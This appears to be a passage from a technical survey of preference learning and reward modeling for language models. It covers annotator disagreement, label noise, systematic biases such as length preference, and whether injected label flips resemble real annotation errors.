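Zhang and colleagues train such a model on graded labels, counting a reward difference below 0.5 in either direction as a tie and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. If two outputs have equal mean rewards and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.3, the model predicts ties 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts ties only 13% of the time and significant preferences 62% of the time, half in each direction. Labels that record only the winner would be split 50–50 in both cases.

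On MultiPref, the model scored 0.62 at identifying divided pairs, compared with 0.46 for Bradley–Terry, and the two were equally accurate at predicting individual preferences. A score of 0.62 is useful but far from reliable. An earlier version that ignored ties and grades scored 0.55, and its accuracy was only 53%.

Part of the difficulty, as Fang and colleagues explain, is that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Multiplying them all by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. Their solution is to also ask people whether each output clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people say an output clears the low bar and 16% say it clears the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the answers are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation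 is 2.

In experiments with MultiPref, the extra questions raised RewardBench accuracy to between 78% and 82%, compared with 73% for the same kind of model without them. But the answers came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from a range of people. The gain may therefore come from the judges' knowledge, and the learned spread does not necessarily measure human disagreement.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with several, chosen so that the share of functions that prefer one answer to another matches the share of annotators who do. A developer can then train one language model per function and let users pick, or show several answers. The researchers prove that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough to reach an average squared error of ε, so a small set can be fairly accurate.

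However, the functions need not correspond to real groups. Suppose people split evenly on two pairs of answers, one differing in length and the other in tone. Those who like long answers may all like a formal tone, or the two tastes may be unrelated. The split on each pair is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires records of who gave which label.

### The case for carelessness

Frequent splits do not prove that people have different tastes, because mistakes alone could produce about as many. If every pair were clear and each annotator made a mistake 10% of the time, four annotators would split on 34% of pairs and three would split on 27%. Zhang and colleagues found similar rates of 39% and 24%, although their definition of a split leaves out some mild disagreements. The many ties in MultiPref are better evidence for close calls, since a mistake on a clear pair would rarely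 produce a tie.

Other splits may reflect the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as opinions formed on the spot, and only one case as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, these percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are overall. But a soft label would represent such ratings as disagreement between people.

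Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing many of these cases to simple inattention, which better screening would remove. They report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and subject of the prompt. One annotator rated the harm of two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

Developers can remove some errors without discarding honest disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that logically contradict each other but keeps differences of degree. For example, two annotators may agree that A is good and better than B, but one rates B normal and the other rates it bad. Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier because it can change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated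 prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

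## The view that the errors that matter are systematic

Careless evaluators disagree at random, and people with different tastes disagree in patterns, so a large dataset contains some evidence of both. But a systematic error can occur without causing any disagreement. If most evaluators reward length, their labels agree with one another and look the same as the labels of people for whom longer answers really are better.

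*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models readily learn systematic errors. It focuses on bias caused by the state raters are in while they work. This bias pushes preferences in one direction, is concentrated on prompts where the rater's state affects judgement, and can affect many raters at once if they share working conditions.

Some biases of this kind are easy to measure in models that judge text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on pairs of answers built to differ in a feature such as verbosity. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the presence of the features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people, so the models favored features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

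### Two sets of scores, one set of labels

Let r(x, y) be the true quality of an output and b(x, y) a consistent bias, such as a bonus for length. If evaluators judge by the sum of the two, they prefer output A to output B with probability

σ([r(x, A) + b(x, A)] − [r(x, B) + b(x, B)]).

A second group of evaluators could have no bias, but a true quality of r + b. They would choose A with the same probability as the first group on every pair. The two groups' labels would then have the same distribution, so any method that uses only the outputs and the labels would give the same results for both. On a pair that r and r + b rank differently, a method that picks the better output with probability p for one group would do so with probability 1 − p for the other.

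The argument applies to every loss, filter and estimate of the flip rate. The biased labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of r + b and no flips, so a good estimator of the flip rate will return zero.

Suppose that the longer of two answers is slightly worse, with a true score difference of −0.4, and that evaluators add 1.25 points for length. This bias raises the perceived difference to 0.85, so they choose the longer answer 70% of the time instead of 40%. Collecting more labels then makes the majority more likely to favor the wrong answer. A single label is right 30% of the time, the majority of five labels 16% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 2% of the time.

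Training then amplifies the error, because the best policy scales each output's probability by exp(reward/β). If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.5, the best policy produces the shorter answer 2.2 times as often as the longer one under the true scores, but the longer one 5.5 times as often as the shorter one under the biased scores.

When labels flip at random and fewer than half of them flip, the output that most evaluators prefer still gets most of the labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise that leaves every majority in place "class-preserving" and proves that, under such noise, a classifier is the most accurate on the noisy labels exactly when it is the most accurate on the clean labels.

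Some systematic errors, such as position bias, can be corrected. If the developer shows outputs in random order, a habit of choosing the left-hand one has the same effect on average as flipping labels at random, as in the theory behind SymPO. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that when error rates are unknown but do not depend on content, noisy labels determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes. Comparisons in random order meet this condition. Length bias is harder to correct because a developer can't randomize the lengths of two answers as easily as their positions.

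### Why a simpler explanation does not help

The same problem arises whenever someone tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so observing behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

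Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not settle the matter, because several absurd explanations are among the simplest. These include that the person wants exactly what they do and never errs, that they want the exact opposite and always fail, and that they want nothing and follow a fixed routine. A realistic account of human biases takes longer to write down than any of these. When evaluators reward length in comparisons, a preference for simple explanations favors the conclusion that they have no bias.

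Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and it makes no assumptions about how rational people are. Developers are usually willing to assume that evaluators mostly choose what they consider better. That assumption rules out the absurd cases, but it does not distinguish a bias for length from a real preference for it. Someone has to decide which reasons for a choice should count, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions.

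Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for a person who learns by trial and error. A user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose that the user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. The user makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time, so the system's estimate of the chance that the user is biased should never change, however long it watches.

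### What corrections do to a biased majority

Return to the pairs on which evaluators report the worse output as better 70% of the time. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 10% and corrects for it gets

(0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75.

The correction raises confidence in the error from 70% to 75%, because it moves every preference away from 50%. Assuming a higher flip rate raises that confidence further. The table gives each method's learned preference for the worse output, assuming unlimited data and a flexible model.

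| Method | Preference for the worse output |
|---|---|
| cDPO, 10% | 66% |
| DPO | 70% |
| rDPO or flip likelihood, 10% | 75% |
| rDPO or flip likelihood, 20% | 83% |
| Symmetric loss | towards 100% |
| Dropping every label the model contradicts | 100% |

Smoothing does the least harm, but only because it makes the model less confident about everything.

Filters do more damage because they remove the evidence against the error. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 labels on pairs of this type, 700 wrong and 300 correct. After ordinary training, the wrong labels have a margin of 0.85 and the correct ones a margin of −0.85, so the correct labels have the highest losses. Dropping the 20% of labels with the highest losses, the share the ROPO paper recommends, removes 200 correct labels and no wrong ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 70% to 87.5%.

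PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, would go further. Its standardized margins would be −1.53 for the correct labels and +0.65 for the wrong ones. With equal constants for the three states, it would give the correct labels a "flipped" weight of 98% and the wrong labels a "clean" weight of 79%.

Held-out data would not expose the mistake if the same evaluators labeled it. A model that always favors the worse output agrees with 70% of the held-out labels, while a model that always favors the better one agrees with 30%. Cross-validation would therefore select the settings under which the model best learns the bias.

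### When the majority survives

The argument is weaker when a bias leaves most labels correct on every type of pair. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies labels that flip with unknown probabilities, which vary between examples. If those probabilities depend only on the example and are below one half, any method that would eventually find the best classifier for the noisy labels also finds the best one for the clean labels. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore learn the right order from enough comparisons, even if evaluators err more often on some topics than on others.

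If errors go in only one direction, most labels can favor the less preferred answer even when the flip probability is below one half. Suppose that 40% of evaluators prefer the longer answer, and that 30% of those who prefer the shorter one choose the longer one anyway. The longer answer then gets 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of the labels. The same bias would not reverse the majority if the preference for the shorter answer were strong enough. If everyone preferred the shorter answer, the longer one would get only 30% of the labels.

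In the r + b model, a bias likewise reverses the majority only where it exceeds the true score difference. A length bonus of 0.5 reverses pairs on which the shorter answer is better by less than 0.5. If the differences between longer and shorter answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the bonus reverses 13% of pairs. Mistakes do the least harm on these pairs, which is a reasonable reply to the claim that systematic errors make correction pointless. But a policy can exploit a bias beyond the range of the training data, for example by writing answers longer than any that the evaluators saw.

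Even when bias doesn't reverse the order of two answers, it changes the size of the learned preference. If the shorter answer is better by 2 points, unbiased evaluators choose it 88% of the time. If evaluators add 1.25 points to the longer answer for its length, this falls to 68%, and the learned difference in reward shrinks from 2 points to 0.75.

A low average error rate can hide systematic errors. An average of 10% can mean that 10% of the labels are wrong on every pair, so the majority label is still correct, or that all the labels are wrong on a tenth of the pairs. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate, however many noisy examples it has. Ordinary training on the noisy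 labels already achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, though more elaborate methods can do better on particular kinds of noise.

### Flips that follow a feature

A model with few parameters can go wrong even when a flexible one would not, because errors on one type of pair affect its predictions on others. Luo and colleagues give an extreme example for linear models, in which the learned preference is a direction in a space of features. If the labels are reversed on exactly those pairs that the true direction and a wrong one rank differently, the labels on clear pairs fit the wrong direction perfectly. When features spread evenly in all directions, reversing 20% of the labels this way moves the best fit by 36 degrees. RW-DPO, which starts from that fit, would correct almost nothing.

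Their simulations are less extreme. Flips follow a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the chance of a flip rises by a factor of about 7.4 for each standard deviation of that feature. The flips tilted the direction that DPO learned when the features were skewed, but not when they followed a symmetric bell curve. The table gives averages over flip rates from 10 to 40% with skewed features, and every method was again tuned on clean labels.

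| Method | Direction error in radians | Direction error in degrees | Relative error of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.591 | 33.9 | 0.666 |
| rDPO | 0.592 | 33.9 | 0.556 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.571 | 32.7 | 0.530 |
| RW-DPO | 0.566 | 32.4 | 0.526 |
| Training on correct labels | 0.153 | 8.8 | 0.167 |

The flips increased DPO's error by about 25 degrees, and RW-DPO, the best of the methods, reduced it by 1.4 degrees. As with random flips, the corrections mainly restored the size of the margins and hardly improved the ranking of outputs.

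This design is also an easier case than the r + b model, because the feature makes some labels less reliable but evaluators do not reward the feature itself. If they did, symmetric features would offer no protection, since the labels would follow the direction of r + b.

An experiment with a language model gives a more hopeful picture. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data after reversing labels according to response length, which created a bias towards shorter answers. Their method, GAPO, doesn't model label errors. It tests how fragile each pair's margin is, where the margin is the difference in average log-probability per token:

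1. Move the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the average margin of the current batch fastest.
2. Measure how far each pair's own margin falls. Call this drop Γ.
3. Restore the parameters and train with a weight of βσ(γ − βΓ) on each pair, where β and γ are constants. Pairs whose margins fall further get less weight.

The table gives accuracy on test comparisons.

| Labels reversed by length | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
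|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO fits the argument about filters. It gives more weight to labels that match the model's current ranking, and it did worse than guessing when 20% or more of the labels were systematically wrong. When the researchers reversed 40% of labels at random instead, it still reached 58.8%. GAPO did better than both other methods at systematic error rates of 10, 20 and 30%, so a method with no information about the bias can still reduce the damage.

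The result is consistent with the non-identifiability argument, since a method can do well on one bias if its built-in assumptions happen to suit that bias. GAPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, while DPO adds them up, so the two methods treat length differently. The length test did not include SimPO, an earlier method that also averages and would have been the natural comparison. GAPO's advantage also disappeared at 40%, where it only tied with DPO. The evidence that GAPO gives less weight to bad labels comes from random flips. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight of flipped pairs after one epoch was a modest 16.9% below that of clean pairs.

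### Measuring the bias directly

To separate r from b, a developer needs information that the labels do not contain, such as results from a test in which the quality of the outputs is known. Suppose evaluators compare an answer with a padded copy of equal quality. If they choose the padded copy 78% of the time, the length bonus is log(0.78/0.22), or about 1.25 points. In the earlier example, the labels imply a score difference of 0.85 in favor of the longer answer. Subtracting the bonus gives the true difference, −0.4.

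*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses the same idea to repair preference models, by adding training pairs that penalise them for choosing an answer because of a biased feature. The idea relies on the assumption that the feature adds no quality. If padding makes answers slightly worse, the test underestimates the bias. A developer who instead estimates the effect of length from ordinary comparisons can't tell how much of it is bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

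The developer also has to think of a bias before correcting it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes verbosity and formatting habits as easier to detect than sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. Sycophancy often falls outside the criteria that developers give labelers. The correction must also represent the bias, and FA-DPO's six features could not represent a preference for longer outputs. Audits can help find biased labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) does this by estimating how each label affects a reward model's performance.

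Biechy and colleagues show that deliberate tests can detect some biases but not others. Their observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while a confident user with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. After enough failures, the observer can detect the bias with high probability from a single further choice. But if a user's only bias is to overlook some successes, forced failures don't reveal it, because biased and unbiased users both see them as failures.

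### Trusted labels

A second source of information is a small set of labels that the developer trusts. Comparing two groups of evaluators shows how their biases differ but not which group is closer to the truth, so the developer has to decide that one group is right.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes human labels as the truth and uses them to correct a much larger set of labels from an AI judge. Its method, DDPO, needs some pairs with both kinds of label. It computes the DPO loss on those pairs with the judge's labels and again with the human labels, and subtracts the difference from the loss on the large set. If the human-labeled answers came from a different model than the answers in the large set, DDPO also reweights them to resemble those answers.

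Suppose that the judge prefers the longer answer on 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 further pairs of the same type, the judge prefers it 70% of the time and people prefer it 40% of the time. The DPO loss is linear in the share of labels on each side, so the correction amounts to

0.70 − (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.40.

This works whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. Whether it beats training on the human labels alone depends on how often the judge and the people agree on individual pairs. If their labels are independent, the corrected share in this example has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, against 2.2 for the human labels alone. If they usually agree, the judge's labels help a great deal. In the theory of Xia and colleagues, the error from having only n human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement. At 10% disagreement, a tenth as many human labels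 would keep this part of the error the same.

They tested DDPO on film reviews by reversing 40% of the labels, then restoring the correct ones on a fifth of the pairs. The trained model beat its starting point on 93.3% of prompts, compared with 83.9% for DPO on the mixed labels and 96.1% for DPO on correct labels. They reversed the labels at random, so the test does not show that the method removes a systematic bias. They also did not compare it with DPO on the trusted fifth alone, so those labels might account for much of the gain. DDPO also cannot remove the judge's bias toward length if people share that bias.

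### Causal assumptions

Causal inference is a third approach for cases where the circumstances of labeling distort the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) sets out assumptions under which observed preferences reveal the causal effect of an answer on a label. One assumption is that no hidden factor influences both which answers evaluators see and how they judge them. It fails when users with different objectives write different prompts and judge the answers by different standards.

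Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to remove such distortions from DPO. In Anthropic's dialogue data, some people were seeking help while others were probing for harmful behavior, and each group had its own instructions for choosing the better answer. Let u be this context. The proposed adjustment estimates the preference within each context and then averages over contexts with fixed weights:

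P(A preferred to B) = Σ_u P(A preferred to B | u) P(u).

Suppose that for requests about hacking a phone, evaluators prefer a refusal 90% of the time in the harmlessness task and 30% in the helpfulness task, and that 80% of the labels on such requests come from the harmlessness task. DPO learns a preference for refusal of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. With equal weights, the adjusted preference is 60%. The 60% figure is right only if the developer wants both tasks to count equally on every prompt. For requests like these, the harmlessness labels may be the better guide.

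The published algorithm does not seem to make this adjustment. It inserts each context into every prompt but keeps the same label, whichever context the label came from. A flexible model would then learn the pooled 78% under every context, just as DPO does. Le and colleagues report better results than DPO, but these may come from training on several versions of each prompt. A correct version would have to use each label only with the context it came from.

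The adjustment also assumes that the developer has recorded every relevant context, which the developer cannot confirm from the labels. Even if this is true, the adjustment would not remove a bias for length. Length is part of the answer, so the causal effect of an answer on the label includes whatever evaluators add for length. If they add 1.25 points in every context, the adjusted preference still includes those 1.25 points.

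## Whether real annotation errors resemble injected flips

Most of the evidence for robust preference learning comes from errors that researchers injected themselves. They take a public dataset, swap the two outputs in each pair with probability ε, train every method on the corrupted data and compare the resulting models. Cho and colleagues, for example, swapped 5, 10, 20 and 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained each method on the same corrupted copies. This procedure is easy to run and repeat, and the experimenter knows which labels changed. But it produces exactly the errors that rDPO and the flip likelihood assume, so good results are weak evidence about real labels unless annotators err in a similar way.

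### Defects of the recipe

The first defect is that the original labels already contain mistakes. If a share ν of them are wrong and researchers then swap a random share ε, the total error rate is

ν(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ν).

With 15% natural errors, the condition with no injected flips has 15% wrong labels, and the condition with 10% injected flips has 22%. Some injected flips correct labels that were already wrong.

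This also distorts measures of detection. If a dataset of 10,000 pairs has 1,500 natural errors and an experimenter swaps 1,000 pairs at random, the swaps create about 850 new errors and repair about 150 old ones, leaving 2,200 wrong labels. A perfect detector would flag all 2,200, but an experimenter who counts only swapped pairs as flips would calculate its precision as 39% and conclude that it had missed 150 flips. The low precision that Luo and colleagues measured in their language model may therefore be partly an artifact of this way of counting. Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn against treating PLC-DPO's weights as judgments about which labels are wrong.

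*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) roughly compares the natural noise in four datasets by adding random flips to each and measuring how soon the reward model's confidence falls towards 50%. It fell soonest for Anthropic's dialogue data and for LMSYS, a set of chatbot conversations. The researchers take this as a sign that these two datasets had more noise to begin with. But the result for Anthropic's data could equally come from pairs that are hard to rank, because the two responses in each pair are much more alike than in UltraFeedback.

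Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by generating the original labels from a reward model that they define as correct, as do researchers who use simulated teachers in control tasks. This guarantees clean labels, but the test then contains no human errors.

These tests are also flawed because the tester often gives the method the known flip rate or tunes it on clean labels, and a developer with real data has neither. The type of flip also affects how useful a correction looks. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, RW-DPO reduced DPO's average parameter error by 40% when the flips were random, but by only 21% when they depended on a feature of the outputs.

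### Are clear pairs as error-prone as close ones?

Random flips are equally likely on clear and close pairs, whereas human disagreement seems to be more common on close ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares judgements of text and audio, found that human raters agreed with each other more when AI ratings of the two responses differed.

The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that people are inconsistent on clear pairs too. If each judgement independently matches a person's usual preference with probability p, two judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The observed agreement rates of 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones then imply that people depart from their usual preference about 15% and 29% of the time. A constant flip rate would make these two departure rates equal, while Bradley–Terry alone would put the rate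 for strong preferences close to zero if "much better" meant a large score difference. Real errors may fall between these two models, but with 75 comparisons the agreement rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so the difference could be chance. Both departure rates are also inflated because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) injects more flips in close cases. Its labels record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, and the researchers keep the correct label with probability σ(m/τ), where m is the difference between the two margins and τ sets the amount of noise. They consider this more realistic than uniform flips. Applied to ordinary comparisons, though, it would be an easy test. With τ = 2, evaluators would pick the better output with probability σ(d/2), where d is the margin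 between the two outputs, so DPO would learn half of every margin, and halving β would correct for this.

Neither method of injecting random flips favors one direction on average, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators in two datasets leaned one way.

### Tracing wrong labels with influence functions

To find natural errors, someone has to look at the original labels again. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* describes a way to choose which ones to look at. The researchers trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, then estimated how each label affected the model's loss on a small trusted set:

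influence = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Let H be the curvature of the loss and ∇ℓ the gradient on one training pair. As in robust statistics, −H⁻¹∇ℓ describes how the parameters shift when that pair gets slightly more weight. Its dot product with ∇L_trusted, the gradient on the trusted set, gives the resulting change in the trusted loss. A large positive value means the pair's label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted labels. Because the model had 42 million trainable parameters, the researchers approximated H⁻¹ and compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers.

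They built a separate trusted set for each bias. To find labels that favored length, they used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also short. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective. About 50 pairs would have been enough for length, but the trusted pairs need to resemble the training data. In a trial with labels reversed to favor longer answers, a reversed label had a higher influence score than an unreversed one 80% of the time. This fell to 62% when the trusted pairs came from HelpSteer2.

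To check the original labels, four people judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random pairs, without seeing those labels.

| Test | Pairs | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length | Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy | Top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy | Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method clearly finds labels that new judges reject, but it is less clear that those labels are errors. Two of the four judges were co-authors of the paper, who could not see the labels but knew which biases the study was about. The 33% rate for random pairs in the sycophancy test is also no higher than the rate of about 37% at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers. In the length test, the rate for random pairs was only 13%. Sampling error can hardly explain a 20-point gap, so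 the two tests must have differed in their data or in how strictly people judged.

What counts as a mistake also depends largely on the trusted set. When the researchers replaced the short answers with a set in which the better answer was long, a reversed label outranked an unreversed one only 20% of the time, so the method mostly flagged the wrong pairs. Reversing the labels with the most harmful influence raised accuracy on the short-answer set to 64.1%, compared with 58.5% for a model trained on the original labels, but lowered accuracy on the long-answer set from 41.8% to 38.1%. Since the better answers in both sets were supposed to be helpful, part of this correction shifted the model's preference toward short answers rather than fixing mistakes.

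The results also don't prove that annotators favor length, because a careless click on the longer answer would raise the loss on the short-answer set just as much as a biased choice. One could tell the two apart by counting how many of the wrong labels in a random sample of pairs favor the longer answer. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs, about half of the careless errors would favor it.

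### Audits with AI judges

AI judges make larger audits practical. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) checked all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data for labels that conflict with those of similar prompts. For each pair, they showed a language model the 15 nearest neighbors, one at a time, as labeled examples and averaged how much each example changed the probability of the pair's recorded label. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual averages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most.

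Gemini judged the label wrong for 32.4% of the flagged pairs and 14.9% of random ones. On the test split, which researchers use to measure accuracy, the figures were 31.5% and 18.4%. In some of these pairs, annotators had chosen a response with harmful instructions over a safe refusal. These choices may not all be mistakes, since annotators were given different guidelines for the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks.

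The rate for random pairs depends heavily on the judge's own accuracy. If 6% of labels are wrong and the judge errs independently on 10% of pairs, it will fault

0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 14.8%

of them, almost exactly what Song and colleagues observed. They had two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, repeat the audit of the test split, and all three agreed on only 48% of pairs. Of the 191 test errors that Gemini confirmed, at least two models confirmed 118 and all three confirmed 38. The higher rate among flagged pairs is more convincing, because an equally error-prone judge saw both groups.

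These natural errors resemble injected flips in one respect. After DPO training on all the data, the model ranked the two outputs as labeled on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors, so methods that look for labels that disagree with the model's ranking would find many of them. But they are harder to spot in another respect, because many of the flagged labels looked ordinary on their own and stood out only beside their neighbors. Filters that scored each pair in isolation before training missed over 99% of these labels. An error that the neighbors share would not stand out, so the audit is poorly suited to finding the systematic mistakes that worry critics most.

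Estimates for this one dataset vary threefold.

| Source | Basis | Labels counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* | Four people, random pairs, two tests | 13%; 33% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random pairs, training and test splits | 14.9%; 18.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, in RLTHF | Labels that a reward model contradicted, which they reversed | 25% |
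| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Estimated noise ratio | 39.0% |

The noise rate of UltraFeedback, which many injection experiments treat as clean, is also hard to determine. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts it at 6.1%. But *UltraFeedback* (2023) compared GPT-4, which supplied the dataset's labels, with three human annotators on 400 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time. The remaining 31% is not an error rate, because only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback and ties counted as a separate answer. However, a method that fits the "clean" labels perfectly may be learning GPT-4's biases along with human preferences.

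### What happened in image classification

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) directly compared human and artificial errors in image classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid three crowd workers to label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. The correct classes were already known. A single label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label 9% of the time. The researchers also built a "worst" set by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, which made 40% of labels wrong.

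Workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than with animals, and their errors also varied with the kind of image within a class. To test this variation within classes, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and compared the errors in each group with artificial errors that had the same average rates for each class. The real and artificial errors differed by far more than chance could explain.

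In their counts, all three workers gave the same label to 60.27% of images and the correct label to 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for 0.48%, about 240 images. If the workers had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the other nine classes, we would expect three or four such images.

Wei and colleagues then trained the same methods on the human errors and on the matched artificial ones. The table gives test accuracy for the "worst" set. The figures for the artificial errors are derived from the gaps the paper reports.

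| Method | Approach | Human errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No correction | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Forward correction | Builds flip rates into the likelihood | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Co-teaching+ | Two networks pick low-loss examples for each other | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| CAL | Allows errors to depend on the image | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Divide-Mix | Discards suspect labels but keeps the images | 92.6% | 92.9% |

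Human errors did much more damage to standard training, which lost nine points, partly because the network memorised wrong human labels more easily than artificial ones. People tend to err on images that are misleading, which makes their errors easier to learn. With artificial errors, Co-teaching+ and CAL did slightly worse than no correction, but with human errors they did better by 5.6 and 7.7 points. An injection test can therefore understate a method's value as well as exaggerate it. Forward correction, the method most similar to the flip likelihood, helped little in either case.

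But the gap for standard training was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the ELR method did slightly better with human errors than with artificial ones. The "worst" set also exaggerates the problem, because normal labeling doesn't involve picking out the wrong answers. With one ordinary label per image, standard training lost between 4.5 and 6 points.

Only part of this carries over to comparisons. Annotators still err more on some items than on others, but with two possible labels and outputs in random order, there are no confusable classes like truck and automobile. Preference data also contains errors that tiny photographs hardly produce, such as those caused by a shared liking for long answers. Comparisons also lack an agreed correct answer. Even in CIFAR-100, some "errors" were defensible, as when workers labeled a photograph of a man holding a flatfish "man" instead of the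 official "flatfish". Such cases are probably much more common when people judge which of two essays is better.

More realistic artificial errors are a possible compromise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generates errors that depend on the individual input, for images and other kinds of data. The resulting labels stay fairly close to human patterns of disagreement even at high error rates, but the resemblance varies with the type of corruption, so researchers still have to check it against human labels.

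### A fair test

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides an annotator's error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Random flips resemble only the session noise. To measure all three parts, researchers need several annotators per pair, many pairs per annotator, and some pairs that the same person labels twice.

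A fair test of robust preference learning could adapt the CIFAR-10 design as follows:

1. Ordinary annotators label each training pair once, under normal working conditions. Extra annotators label a random sample of the pairs, and some people repeat their own judgements days later.
2. Experts who cannot see these labels judge every pair and discuss their disagreements. They may call a pair a tie or a matter of taste, and such pairs don't count as errors.
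3. The researchers make a control copy of the dataset by taking the experts' labels and flipping them at random, at the error rate they measured in the ordinary labels.
4. Every method trains on both copies without knowing the flip rate and without expert labels for tuning. Plain DPO gets the same amount of tuning as its rivals.
5. Expert labels on new pairs decide which model is best, with separate results for clear pairs, close calls and pairs that differ in length.

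If the methods rank in the same order on both copies, random flips are an adequate substitute for real errors, at least for choosing between methods. If the order changes, the separate results should help explain why.

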